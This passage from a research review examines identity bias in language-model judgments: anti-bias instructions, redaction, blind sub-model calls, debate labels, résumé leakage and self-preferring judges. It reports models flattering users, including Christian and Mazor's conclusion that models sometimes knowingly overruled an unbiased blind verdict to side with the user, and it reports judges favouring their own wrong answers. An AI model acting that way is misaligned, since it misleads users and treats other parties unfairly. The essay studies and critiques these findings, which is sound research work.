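The same instructions made the models' treatment of different groups somewhat more equal. An instruction can do this while moving results away from the blind verdict, because it can push everyone's result in the same direction. In an invented example, the blind log-odds of approving a loan are 1.0, and with race visible they are 1.5 for a Black applicant and 0.8 for a white one. An instruction then raises them to 4.2 and 4.0. The gap between the applicants shrinks from 0.7 to 0.2, but both are now about three logits above the blind verdict, so a bank using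 the model would approve many loans that a blind model would have refused.

Even the improvement between groups was incomplete. When told to ignore gender, Qwen favoured women slightly more than before. In one scholarship case, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 logits with no instruction, but women by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender.

Some of the added distance may come from the extra sentence. Adding the same sentence to the redacted cases would show how much. The cause matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on the instruction, because the answer still differs from the blind verdict.

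People can do something similar fairly well, at least in games. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026) asked 1,001 adults to play Battleship or Hangman as though they didn't already know where the ships were or what the hidden word was. They needed about as many guesses as players who hadn't seen the solution, and other people couldn't tell that they were pretending. Mazor and colleagues' statistical analysis did find some overacting. GPT-4.1's overshoot looks a little like overacting too, but Hangman is very different from a loan decision, and the causes may be quite different.

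Other evidence suggests that models are poor at working out what they would have done in different circumstances. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe changes to a case that would have changed their decision, but the models could not do this reliably.

In the disputes, Christian and Mazor measured how much the log-odds of siding with a party rose when that party became the user. With no instruction, the average rise was 16.10 for Qwen and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. If two flatmates have equally good cases, a rise of 9.34 gives GPT-4.1 about a 99% probability of siding with whichever one is asking. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 favoured the other party in a minority of them.

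Qwen still favoured the user by more than 11 logits under every instruction. GPT-4.1 favoured the user by between 2.5 and 6.6 logits when told to ignore which party was the user or to answer as if it didn't know. When told not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other party by 5.94 logits. A user whose case was as good as their flatmate's would then have only about a 5% chance of winning its support. A developer who checked only whether the model still sided with users might have counted this as a success.

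The size of the original bias is less certain than its direction. Christian and Mazor varied the order of the two accounts, but they always ended by asking whether the model would side "with me or with them", which put the user first. The permitted answers were "You" and "Them". A model biased towards the first option, or towards the word "You", would therefore appear to favour the user. The reversal under the instruction not to be sycophantic shows that GPT-4.1 was responding to more than word order, but some of the 16.10 and 9.34 could still come from the form of the question.

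### A redacted copy in the same conversation

Christian and Mazor next showed the models a redacted case while keeping the original in the conversation. The user presented the full case and asked for a version without race or gender. The researchers then inserted a correct redaction as though the model had written it, so that errors in the model's own rewrite couldn't affect the results. Finally, the user asked the model to imagine that it had never seen the original and to judge only the new version.

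With this instruction, race and gender no longer had a statistically detectable effect on the answers. But the answers were 3.81 logits from the blind verdict for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1, roughly two to three times as far as with no instruction. GPT-4.1 became more favourable to people in general, and Qwen became less favourable.

This is probably because the context still contains the original case and the request to remove race and gender, which makes the purpose of the exercise fairly obvious.

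This method might satisfy an auditor who cares only about equal treatment of groups, though failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that none remains. It would not suit a bank that wanted the decisions its model would have made without knowing who was applying.

### Asking a fresh copy

The method that worked sent the redacted case to a copy of the model that had never seen the original. Christian and Mazor gave each model a tool that sends a prompt to a new copy of the model and returns the answer. In the washing-up dispute, the first copy would read the user's message, with its "my side" and "their side", and write a new prompt that puts both accounts under neutral labels. The second copy would read only that prompt and side with one flatmate. The first copy would then read the verdict and reply to the user.

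The models seldom used the tool unless an instruction gave them a reason to. These are the shares of decisions about people in which they called it:

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% |
| Do not discriminate | 1% | 0% |
| Ignore race and gender | 30% | 24% |
| Say what you would have decided if you didn't know them | 8% | 35% |

Many of the calls were not properly blind. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but when told to ignore them, it left a gendered pronoun in 33% of its calls. It made a call without such pronouns in only about 16% of all cases. Under the same instruction, Qwen left a gendered pronoun in 78% of its calls. Some calls also omitted the question, as if the new copy had access to the earlier conversation.

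In the disputes, Qwen almost never called the tool. Christian and Mazor describe spontaneous calls there as rare for both models, but their appendix shows GPT-4.1 making them roughly 20% to 70% of the time. Unlike in the decisions about people, GPT-4.1 called the tool most often when it had no instruction about bias. Its bigger problem was therefore not how seldom it called the tool, but that its calls often left out information the new copy needed.

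To find out what the models would do with a good call, the researchers wrote one for them. Each model saw a conversation in which it had already sent a correctly redacted case to a new copy and received a "yes" or a "no". The researchers tried both replies for every case and weighted the results by how likely the blind model was to give each. If b is the blind model's probability of yes, then

P(yes) = b × P(yes after a blind yes) + (1 − b) × P(yes after a blind no).

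Suppose b, the probability of a blind yes, is 80%, and the model's final answer is yes 95% of the time after a blind yes and 10% of the time after a blind no. The probability that it finally answers yes is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 78%. If it always gave the blind answer, the probability would be 80%.

In the decisions about people, both models deferred to the blind verdict in the great majority of cases. Their answers came closer to the blind baseline than with any of the instructions alone or with no instruction. No racial group or gender still had a significant advantage. These results assume perfect redaction, which the models often failed to produce themselves, so a product that relied on them to redact would do worse.

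A developer could write the redaction step into the software and take the second copy's verdict as final. The name or label then could not influence the verdict, although other details in the text might still reveal the person's identity. Letting the first copy decide makes more sense where identity might matter to the answer, as in a medical diagnosis. Either way, each judgment takes at least one extra run of the model, which costs money and makes the user wait longer.

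### When the model overrules the blind verdict

In the disputes, the blind copy read the accounts under neutral headings. Both models usually adopted its verdict, but they were more likely to do so when it favoured the user, so they still favoured the user significantly under every instruction, though much less than without the blind verdict. Christian and Mazor conclude that both models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. They argue that a model can no longer be favouring the user by accident when it has been told not to and has an unbiased verdict available.

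Christian and Mazor report deferral rates for Qwen that can't all be right: 85% overall, 94% when the blind verdict favoured the user and 89% when it did not. An overall rate has to lie between the rates of the two groups that make it up. GPT-4.1's rates are consistent, at 79% overall, 83% when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it did not, so they are the safer evidence.

GPT-4.1 overruled the blind verdict in 17% of cases when the verdict favoured the user and in 24% when it did not. Only the difference of 7 percentage points suggests sycophancy, so most of the overruling can't be an attempt to please the user. A model that has read both accounts may have good reason to reject some of the verdicts, because the researchers supplied both possible verdicts for each dispute, including some that the blind copy would hardly ever have given.

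A small leftover bias could produce that difference without any knowledge on the model's part. If the model combines the blind verdict with its own first impression, a lean of about 0.2 logits towards the user would turn a deferral rate of roughly 80% into 83% when the verdict favours the user and 76% when it doesn't. With no blind verdict and no instruction, the equivalent lean was about 4.7 logits. On this account, the blind verdict removed nearly all of the bias, and the rest remained without any decision by the model to keep it. A slight preference for the word "You" would have the same effect, because the model still had to answer "You" or "Them".

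The model had the blind verdict available when it sided with the user, as Christian and Mazor note, but the experiment's one-word answers can't show whether it recognised that its answer was biased and gave it anyway. Asking for the final verdict under neutral letters would test the word-preference explanation, and reading the model's reasoning might show whether it mentions the user's interests when it overrules its copy.

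Even if the stronger claim is wrong, the procedure is useful because it leaves a written record of the redacted prompt, the blind verdict and the final answer. An auditor can use that record to find cases where the final answer differs from the blind verdict in the user's favour, without determining what the model knew.

### Debates between copies of a model

Identity can also affect a judgment when all the participants are models. In a multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The most common answer at the end becomes the group's answer. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether a label showing who wrote an answer changes how much weight a copy gives it. In their main experiments, each of five copies saw its own previous answer and one from another copy, its peer.

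Among the cases in which the two answers differ, conformity is the share in which the copy switches to its peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it keeps its own. High conformity doesn't prove bias, because a copy that was unsure of its first answer may have good reason to switch.

To separate bias from doubt, Choi and colleagues represent a copy's beliefs as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The probability of giving an answer is its weight divided by the total. Let a(own) and a(peer) be the weights on the two answers before the copy reads them. Reading them adds w(own) to one and w(peer) to the other. If T is the new total, then

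conformity = [a(peer) + w(peer)] / T, and

obstinacy = [a(own) + w(own)] / T.

Subtracting the second from the first gives

gap = {[a(peer) − a(own)] + [w(peer) − w(own)]} / T.

The first difference is about belief (how plausible the copy already found each answer), and the second is about identity (how much extra weight an answer gets because of who gave it).

Suppose a copy starts with a weight of 3 on its own answer, 2 on its peer's and 1 on everything else. It then adds 1 to its own answer and 3 to its peer's, so the total weight T is 10. It switches 50% of the time and keeps its answer 40% of the time, even though it initially favoured its own. If it couldn't tell which answer was its own and added 2 to each, it would switch 40% of the time and keep its answer 50% of the time. The switching rate minus the keeping rate would fall from 0.1 to −0.1, and the labels would account for all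 of that 0.2 change.

Choi and colleagues removed the labels and put the two answers in random order. Since the copies are identical, each is as likely as its peer to hold the answer that the model finds more plausible, so the belief differences should cancel out over many questions. The gap without labels should then be close to zero. They tested five models on four sets of questions, and these are some of the results:

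| Model | Questions | Gap with labels | Gap without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | Medicine | 0.608 | 0.024 |
| Qwen-7B | Sentence completion | 0.507 | −0.032 |
| Llama-8B | Medicine | 0.151 | −0.157 |
| Mistral-7B | School maths | −0.302 | −0.157 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | School maths | 0.190 | 0.111 |
| Mistral-7B | Graduate-level science | 0.005 | −0.082 |

With identity labels, Qwen-32B switched to its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements about medicine and kept its own in 19%. Without labels, it switched in 51% and kept its own in 49%. Labels shifted copies towards their peer's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Both exceptions involved Mistral-7B, which favoured its own answers on school maths.

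In 4 of the 20 combinations, the gap was further from zero without labels than with them. Chance may explain some of this, particularly on easier questions where copies seldom disagree. Llama-8B's gap of −0.157 is large enough to suggest another cause as well, but Choi and colleagues list the gaps without margins of error, so it is hard to be sure.

The labels may also account for less of the effect than the formula attributes to them. The ordinary prompt always put the copy's own answer before its peer's, while the anonymous prompt shuffled them. Under the ordinary prompt, a model that favours whatever it read last would look as if it were deferring to its peer. That prompt also introduced the peer's answer as the opinion of "other agents" and then told the copy to consider "these agents' opinions", which sounds like a request to give the peer's answer more weight than its own. In the anonymous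 prompt, the same words applied to both answers. Removing the labels while keeping the order fixed would help separate these influences. A developer who only wants a less lopsided debate can use the anonymous prompt without knowing which influence mattered.

A copy should switch when its peer is right, so an even split between switching and staying isn't valuable in itself. Choi and colleagues counted how often a copy abandoned a right answer for a wrong one, and how often it corrected a wrong answer after seeing a right one. For Qwen-32B on medicine, anonymity cut the rate of abandoning right answers by 64.3% and the rate of corrections by 14.9%. This tradeoff is favorable if a copy is right and its peer wrong as often as the reverse, which should be the case when the copies are identical.

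Yet the debates' final answers stayed about as accurate in the three models for which Choi and colleagues report accuracy. Their proof that anonymity shouldn't be expected to raise accuracy assumes that copies are drawn no more strongly to right answers than to wrong ones. That seems inconsistent with their own counts, in which copies without labels became much better at resisting wrong answers and only slightly worse at accepting right ones. A simpler explanation for the steady accuracy is that a majority vote among five copies often comes out the same when one of them changes its answer.

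They also looked at five cases in which a Llama copy started with the right answer, kept it in the ordinary debate and changed it in the anonymous one. In four of them, the copy gave all the answers equal weight and settled on a wrong one. A label that makes a model less likely to change its answer is therefore sometimes useful, if the first answer was right.

Hiding the source could do more harm when one participant really is an expert. To test this, Choi and colleagues told one Qwen-7B copy to act as a doctor and another as a general assistant. When labels were removed, the share of disagreements in which other copies adopted the doctor's answer fell from 52% to 35%, and the assistant's share fell from 64% to 43%, a drop of a third for both. But the "doctor" was no better at medical questions than the assistant, so the copies lost nothing by ignoring the title. The samples may also have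 been tiny, since the exact rates match a fall from 12 to 8 out of 23 cases for the doctor and from 9 to 6 out of 14 for the assistant.

The bias also depends on how the debate is set up. It was stronger in the second round than in the first. Giving the copies different roles, such as doctor and programmer, reduced it. Choi and colleagues write that more peers can increase the bias, but in their appendix experiment, Qwen-7B showed less bias with four disagreeing peers than with one.

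### Rewording the user's opinion

A user can turn a claim into a question, which keeps the subject but hides that the opinion is theirs. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, tested this with 40 debatable questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They wrote ten other versions of each question, including a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that...") and a conviction ("I am convinced that..."), for and against. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all 440 prompts, and two models graded the replies for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15.

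Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. The other versions scored higher, and the more certain the user sounded, the higher the score. The researchers then tried three ways of reducing sycophancy. The figures below come from their statistical model, in which lower numbers mean less sycophancy and zero is the average across conditions, not an absence of sycophancy.

| What the answering model received | Estimate |
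|---|---|
| The user's claim | 1.13 |
| The claim, with an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The claim, with an instruction to restate it as a question and answer that | 0.16 |
| Only a question, written from the claim by a separate model | −0.55 |

The best result again came from keeping the user's opinion out of the answering model's context. Restating the claim in the same context helped less, but still beat the plain instruction. This is more encouraging than the failure of Christian and Mazor's redacted copy, though Dubois and colleagues measured something different. They graded how sycophantic a reply sounded and didn't compare it with a blind verdict.

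That measure probably overstates how well the method works. The graders looked for excessive agreement, flattery and reluctance to disagree. A reply to a neutral question has no stated opinion to agree with, so it would tend to score low even if the model's conclusion were unchanged. A better test would compare the model's conclusions for users who made opposite claims. If a separate model turns both claims into the same question, the answering model can't tailor its conclusion to either of them.

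*Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary for a wider audience, suggests that developers add an instruction to rephrase the user's input as a question, and that users ask "Is X true?" instead of saying they believe X. The advice is easy to follow, but it comes from single exchanges with artificial prompts on questions that have no clear right answer. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewording could change what a user meant or make a reply less comforting when comfort is appropriate. Rewording can also remove evidence, such as the plumber's opinion about the valve.

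Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped much less, lowering the estimate from 1.42 to 1.19, while the instruction not to be sycophantic lowered it to 0.73. The small effect isn't surprising, because "the user" still identifies whose opinion it is. To work, a rewording has to hide that the opinion belongs to the person asking, as "Person Q's side" does in the flatmates' dispute.

Some third-person prompts give the model a persona without hiding the user. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, told models to answer as "Andrew", an independent thinker. In one test, they gave each model a position to defend while the user repeatedly disagreed without giving reasons. Qwen2.5-7B held its position for an average of 0.83 out of five turns with an ordinary prompt and 4.02 turns as Andrew. They report a 63.8% reduction in sycophancy,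 which matches the gain of 3.19 turns divided by five.

The name seems to have mattered, because telling Qwen in the second person that it was an independent thinker raised the figure only to 1.10. But the prompt also described the position as Andrew's, so the model may just have been playing a character well. GPT-4o already lasted 4.67 turns. The Andrew prompt raised this only to 4.83, and the second-person version did slightly better. Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit from any of the prompts when users' questions contained false assumptions. A persona would also do little to make a ruling between two flatmates fair if the model still knew which of them was asking.

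Rewording a prompt to hide the user's opinion can also leave the user's suggested answer in place. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment that separated the user's stance, such as "I think you are wrong", from the answer the user proposed, and attributes almost all of the effect on short factual answers to the proposed answer. Changing "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney" to "Is the capital of Australia Sydney?" hides whose idea it was but keeps Sydney in the prompt. To avoid suggesting an answer, the user has to leave Sydney out and ask what the capital is.

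## What still reveals identity after redaction

A model may still be able to tell whose work it is judging after the name is deleted. Human reviewers sometimes guess the author of an anonymous paper, and models may be better at it. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), models choosing from a few candidate authors picked the right one 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers. Working out an identity may not change a model's verdict, so evaluators need to test separately for leakage and for its effect on the verdict.

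### Nameless résumés in Singapore

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested both with 4,100 résumés that contained no names. They collected 100 Singaporean job advertisements and had a model write one résumé for each. They then made 40 versions of every résumé, keeping the qualifications and work history the same but adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. These details suggested the candidate's gender and whether they were Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian. One version described someone who spoke Malay, practised the martial art silat and helped with crowd control at a mosque.

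The researchers measured how well models could identify the intended group with the F1 score. Suppose 100 résumés are Malay, and a model labels 80 résumés as Malay and is right about 60 of them. Its precision, the share of its labels that are right, is 60/80 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of Malay résumés that it finds, is 60/100 = 0.60. The F1 score combines them:

2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67.

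The models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 when averaged over the ethnic groups, where 1 is a perfect score. For gender, they scored between 0.911 and 0.980.

These scores measure what a model can infer when asked. The prompt told models to guess from stereotypes and to answer "unsure" only if a résumé contained no details that could support a guess. The details were also easy to interpret, since 32 people working in Singapore did about as well as the models. Many real résumés will contain fewer clues.

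All 18 models also judged the applicants without being asked to identify them. In one test, a model compared each résumé with the version that lacked the extra section, with a win counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5. In occupations with a fairly even balance of men and women, Chinese-associated résumés averaged 0.648, Caucasian ones 0.608, Malay ones 0.593 and Indian ones 0.580. When models scored résumés one at a time from 1 to 100, the Malay and Indian groups again tended to rank lowest.

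All four averages are above 0.5, so the extra section helped every ethnic group, but it helped Malay and Indian applicants less. The gap between the best and worst of the eight groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points per model. Chance would produce some gap, but it wouldn't make different models rank the groups in similar orders, as these did.

### Why the order of removal matters

To find out which details revealed ethnicity, Tan and colleagues removed hobbies first, then volunteering, then activities and finally languages. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

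| Details left in the résumé | F1 score for ethnicity |
|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.97 |
| Languages, alone or with one or two other kinds | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| None | 0.13 |
| Activities, volunteering and hobbies, but no languages | Not tested |

The score collapsed only when Tan and colleagues removed languages, the last remaining clue. This shows that languages are enough to reveal ethnicity, but not that models infer it mainly from languages, as the team concluded, or that deleting languages alone would hide it. Volunteering at a mosque may reveal as much as speaking Malay does, but removing it would make no difference while the word "Malay" remained. If the team had removed languages first, whichever detail they removed last might have looked decisive instead.

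In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. All the résumés listed English as the only language, but descriptions of community work, activities and interests suggested that the applicant was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. Chen and Xiao asked nine models to identify each applicant's background or answer that it couldn't be determined.

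On average, the models named the intended group 75.7% of the time. Every model was always right with explicit cues, but accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% with the subtlest ones. The average therefore depends on the researchers' mix of obvious and subtle cues, and doesn't measure how often real résumés reveal a person's group. Still, an employer can't rely on deleting the languages line to hide that information.

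### A gap that vanished when models could declare a tie

Chen and Xiao's models often recognised an applicant's background, but it made little difference to the scores they gave. Any effect common to the models was a gap of less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale between minority and Anglo applicants. Most models also shortlisted every applicant, so their shortlisting rates could not differ between groups.

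One version of the experiment, which forbade ties, nevertheless produced what seemed to be severe discrimination, but the disparity disappeared once Chen and Xiao allowed ties. When models had to choose between two candidates, the selection rate for one group was only 0.39 times the Anglo rate. A model would produce that ratio by choosing the minority candidate in 28 of 100 pairs and the Anglo candidate in 72. Under the four-fifths rule, a rough guide that American regulators use, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of pairs a tie.

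When forced to choose between equally qualified candidates, the models mostly picked whichever came first, but the content of the résumés also mattered. Against a résumé with no additional section, they chose the versions with ethnic cues between 58.8% and 63.4% of the time and a version with neutral content 64.8% of the time, so they seem to have preferred a résumé that looked complete. The lowest rate for an ethnic group in this comparison is 0.93 times the highest, so even among forced choices, the apparent bias depends heavily on which résumé is used for comparison.

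The 0.39 ratio, which Chen and Xiao call spurious, is poor evidence that the models judged minority candidates to be worse. But an employer who makes a model choose between two equal candidates uses the same procedure, and real applicants would lose interviews because of how the model breaks ties. Allowing ties and settling them by lottery would avoid this.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The languages listed on the résumés probably explain part of the disparities in Singapore. Forced choice can't explain them, because Tan and colleagues' prompt allowed ties. In a further test, Tan and colleagues added only the languages line to each résumé, and the Chinese version won most often with all four models. The gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 points for Mistral Small to 13.3 for GPT-5 mini. Chen and Xiao's design ruled out any such effect. It is debatable whether favoring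 résumés for the languages they list is a bias. None of the advertisements required a particular language, but about three-quarters of Singapore's population is Chinese, and Mandarin could be useful to an account manager or a nurse.

The other details in the Singapore résumés also weren't equally impressive. Seven of the ten Chinese versions listed a position or rank in an activity, such as basketball captain, chess club president or cadet sergeant, compared with three of the ten Caucasian versions, one of the ten Indian versions and none of the Malay ones. This roughly matches the order in which the models ranked the groups. Tan and colleagues argue that suitability for the job can't be the whole explanation, because the order was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. But a team captain may look good to employers in all of them. The languages-only test avoids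 this problem, so it is better evidence of a preference for Chinese applicants than the main results are.

Chen and Xiao's experiment was also less likely to find a difference. Their applicants met every essential requirement, whereas Tan and colleagues deliberately gave theirs weaknesses. Tan and colleagues counted how often each group got the top score for a job, which a one-point difference can decide. Chen and Xiao tried this measure too, but with only 20 basic résumés their estimates were too imprecise to be useful. Their limit of 0.13 points applies to an effect that the models share, so opposite biases in different models could cancel out. They also used only open-weight models, while the largest languages-only gap in Singapore came from one of OpenAI's commercial models.

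### Cues that a model adds

Applicants and recruiters increasingly use models to write or tidy résumés, and the model can add clues to the applicant's identity. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) took 30 profiles from a German job-matching service and paired each with 40 names, split evenly between male and female and between German and Turkish. Several models wrote a résumé for every combination. The researchers then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles, so that *Beraterin* (a female consultant) became *Berater*.

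A simple classifier trained on the remaining words correctly predicted the gender of the deleted name for 82.5% of the résumés written by GPT-4o mini and 87.7% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Guessing would get 50%. The classifier's AUC was 0.900 for GPT-4o mini and 0.915 for Gemini. AUC here is the probability that the classifier gives a random résumé written for a man a higher "male" score than a random one written for a woman, so 0.5 would mean no leakage. For ethnicity, the AUC was close to 0.5.

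The most revealing word was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a skilled worker, which the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o mini tended to use forms of *Fachmann* and Gemini tended to use *Profi*. The redaction had merged *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* into one form but left *Fachkraft* separate, so the difference remained. Merging all of these words would remove this clue, though the classifier might still find others.

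The profiles were the same for men and women, so the models must have introduced the difference in wording after reading the name. An employer or applicant can prevent this by removing the name before a model writes anything. Leininger and colleagues didn't test whether the wording changes hiring decisions. Their classifier learned to associate *Fachkraft* with women from nearly a thousand labelled résumés, and a screening model without those examples might never do so.

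### Judges that recognise their own writing

Developers often use one model to compare answers from several, and the judge may recognise its own answer even without a label. Mahbub and Feng (2025) studied this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* with reading-comprehension questions, focusing on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. In these cases, judges tended to prefer the answer they identified as their own, with a correlation of 0.63.

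Replacing two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge more likely to choose the correct answer. Kimi K2's accuracy in these cases rose from 28.8% to 32.2%, and Mistral Small's from 26.8% to 33.5%. Among the main judges, the same edits had much less effect when a model compared two answers by others, so they probably worked by disguising the author rather than by making the answer worse. But recognition may not be the whole explanation, because Mistral Small improved more than Kimi K2 even though it had identified only 8% of its own answers before the edits, compared with 67% for Kimi K2.

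Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected this fuller disguise to help more, but judges became better at recognising their own answers and more likely to prefer those answers when they were wrong. The two answers still supported different options, and the judge apparently chose the one it agreed with.

Redaction can't remove that cue, because the option is what the judge has to assess. It also isn't clear that this is a bias about identity, since a judge with a mistaken belief would prefer the same wrong answer from anyone. Mahbub and Feng recommend that models not judge their own answers and that developers take a majority vote among several judges.

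### What users reveal as they write

A user's identity is harder to redact because every message shows how the user writes. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African-American Vernacular English and one in standard American English. The models rated the African-American versions as less intelligent, less polite and more aggressive. The gap grew when a model rated both tweets together, and in some cases it grew again when the prompt named the dialects.

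*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) cites an experiment by Hofmann and colleagues that came closer to deciding about a person than rating a tweet does. The models gave harsher sentences to defendants whose tweets were in African-American English.

Kearney and colleagues placed 8,011 real conversations before questions about salaries, symptoms, legal rights and other matters where the user's identity should make no difference. The two models they tested recommended lower starting salaries to non-white users than to white users with the same qualifications, though the largest gap was little more than $400. Both models were also less likely to tell older users to see a doctor than younger users with the same symptoms.

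The models probably didn't do this by working out who the user was. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6 to infer users' traits from the same conversations. For five of seven traits, it did no better than always naming the most common group. The statistically significant gaps in recommended salary between the most different groups averaged $342 across three other models, whereas swapping one conversation for another could change a recommended salary by up to $20,000.

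The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's traits did. Llama 3.1 8B recommended higher salaries after a chat about luxury travel and lower ones after a chat about looking for work. Younger users talk about job searches more often, which helps explain why the model recommended slightly lower salaries for them. The topic can therefore act as a proxy for age even if age itself has no direct effect on the model's answer. Asking the question in a new conversation would remove this effect, but deleting every mention of age would not.

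Models do infer traits when the clues are stronger. In the simulated chats of *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), by Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, stereotyped foods and hobbies led models to assume a user's gender or race, sometimes despite what the user had said. When one man asked about clothing design, the model internally represented him as a woman. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), most of six leading models made a similar mistake about age, confidently attributing a young person's formal writing to somebody else. The test was small, but it illustrates how a model could treat people according to an identity they don't have.

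### How much to remove

Deleting every clue to identity may also remove good reasons for the verdict. For example, volunteering may be a new graduate's only experience of managing people. A redactor can delete the languages field by a simple rule, but may have to cut a whole paragraph about community work to remove the clues in it. Any redaction rule has to apply to every applicant. The models in Singapore preferred résumés with the extra section, so deleting it only where it looked revealing would put the applicants who lost it at a disadvantage.

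Rewriting a detail can preserve more useful information than deleting it. "Crowd control during Friday prayers at the mosque" could become "crowd control at a weekly community event", which keeps the responsibility without revealing the religion. An employer who needs a Tamil speaker could record whether each applicant speaks Tamil and leave out all other languages. That would still reveal something about the applicants, but only what the job requires. Rewriting a user's dialect in standard English is riskier because it may change the meaning. If a model does the rewriting, its input shouldn't include the person's name, or it may add clues to their identity, as happened with the German résumés.

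To measure how much redaction worsens a model's judgments, an evaluator can take cases that experts have already rated and compare how closely the model agrees with the experts before and after redaction. The effect can differ between models, as it did in the emergency-department audit, so the evaluator should measure it for each one.

### A leakage check

An evaluator can check for leakage using cases where the person's identity is known, such as past applications from people who have agreed to the test. The results are easier to interpret if each group has the same number of cases. The evaluator redacts the cases, gives each one to the judging model in a new context and asks it to guess the identity. With 100 men and 100 women, random guessing would usually be right between 43% and 57% of the time, so a result of 65% would be strong evidence of leakage. Repeating the test with a "can't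 tell" option gives some idea of whether the model would guess an identity when it doesn't have to.

A word-based classifier like the one in the German experiment is a useful second test, since it can find patterns that a model misses when asked to infer identity. If the cases include several versions of the same résumé, all of them must go in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the classifier may score well just by recognising the résumé. Even if both tests fail, a stronger model might still recover identity.

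If a redacted résumé still reveals identity, the evaluator should test the model with each kind of detail removed separately, and then with only that kind kept. For example, if a model can infer ethnicity from the listed languages alone, but infers it just as well when only the languages are removed, something else in the résumé must also reveal ethnicity. Removing details in a fixed order can miss this.

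The evaluator then tests whether the leak affects the verdict by making matched versions that differ only in the remaining clue, such as captain of a netball team and captain of a basketball team. The model judges them in both orders, with ties allowed. To measure how much the verdict varies anyway, the evaluator repeats prompts and swaps one neutral detail for another equally neutral one. Grouping the verdicts by the identity the model guessed is also useful, since a wrong guess can do harm too.

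Testing only one kind of cue for each group isn't enough to show how a model treats that group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled race through names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels in 14.8 million prompts. The same kind of cue changed the answers in nearly the same way for Black and white users (a correlation of about 0.98). Different kinds of cue for the same group had less similar effects (about 0.66). When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers than white users with some cues and less favourable answers with others.

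If the redacted text still reveals identity but the model's verdicts don't change with it, the evaluator can reasonably leave the text alone and repeat the check when the model changes. If the verdicts do change, the evaluator should remove or reword the clue, as long as the model's verdicts still match the experts' afterwards. When the clue is also relevant to the case, as speaking Mandarin may be for a job in Singapore, someone has to decide how much it should count.

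## Methods that make the model ignore identity it can see

Deleting identity information is sometimes impractical. Clues to a person's identity may appear throughout a résumé, a diagnosis may depend on the patient's sex, and a chatbot replying to one of several flatmates has to identify which one it is talking to.

The easiest alternative to removing identity is to tell the model to ignore it, but this mostly failed when Christian and Mazor tried it. Other researchers have instead changed the model's internal calculations or its training.

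### Anti-bias instructions in realistic hiring tests

Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed most racial and gender bias from hiring tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this held for prompts closer to what an employer would write. They took about 110 real résumés from IT workers, varied the name and pronouns to suggest different races and genders, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring. The figures below are averages over all four instructions.

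In the simple version, four open-weight models had racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the passages on Meta's page about wanting many different voices made little difference.

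The simple test may also have made the instructions look more effective than they were. Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates in that test and Gemma 2 27B accepted 95%, so acceptance rates had little room to differ between groups. In the realistic version, Mistral Small accepted 40% and Gemma 2 27B accepted 80%.

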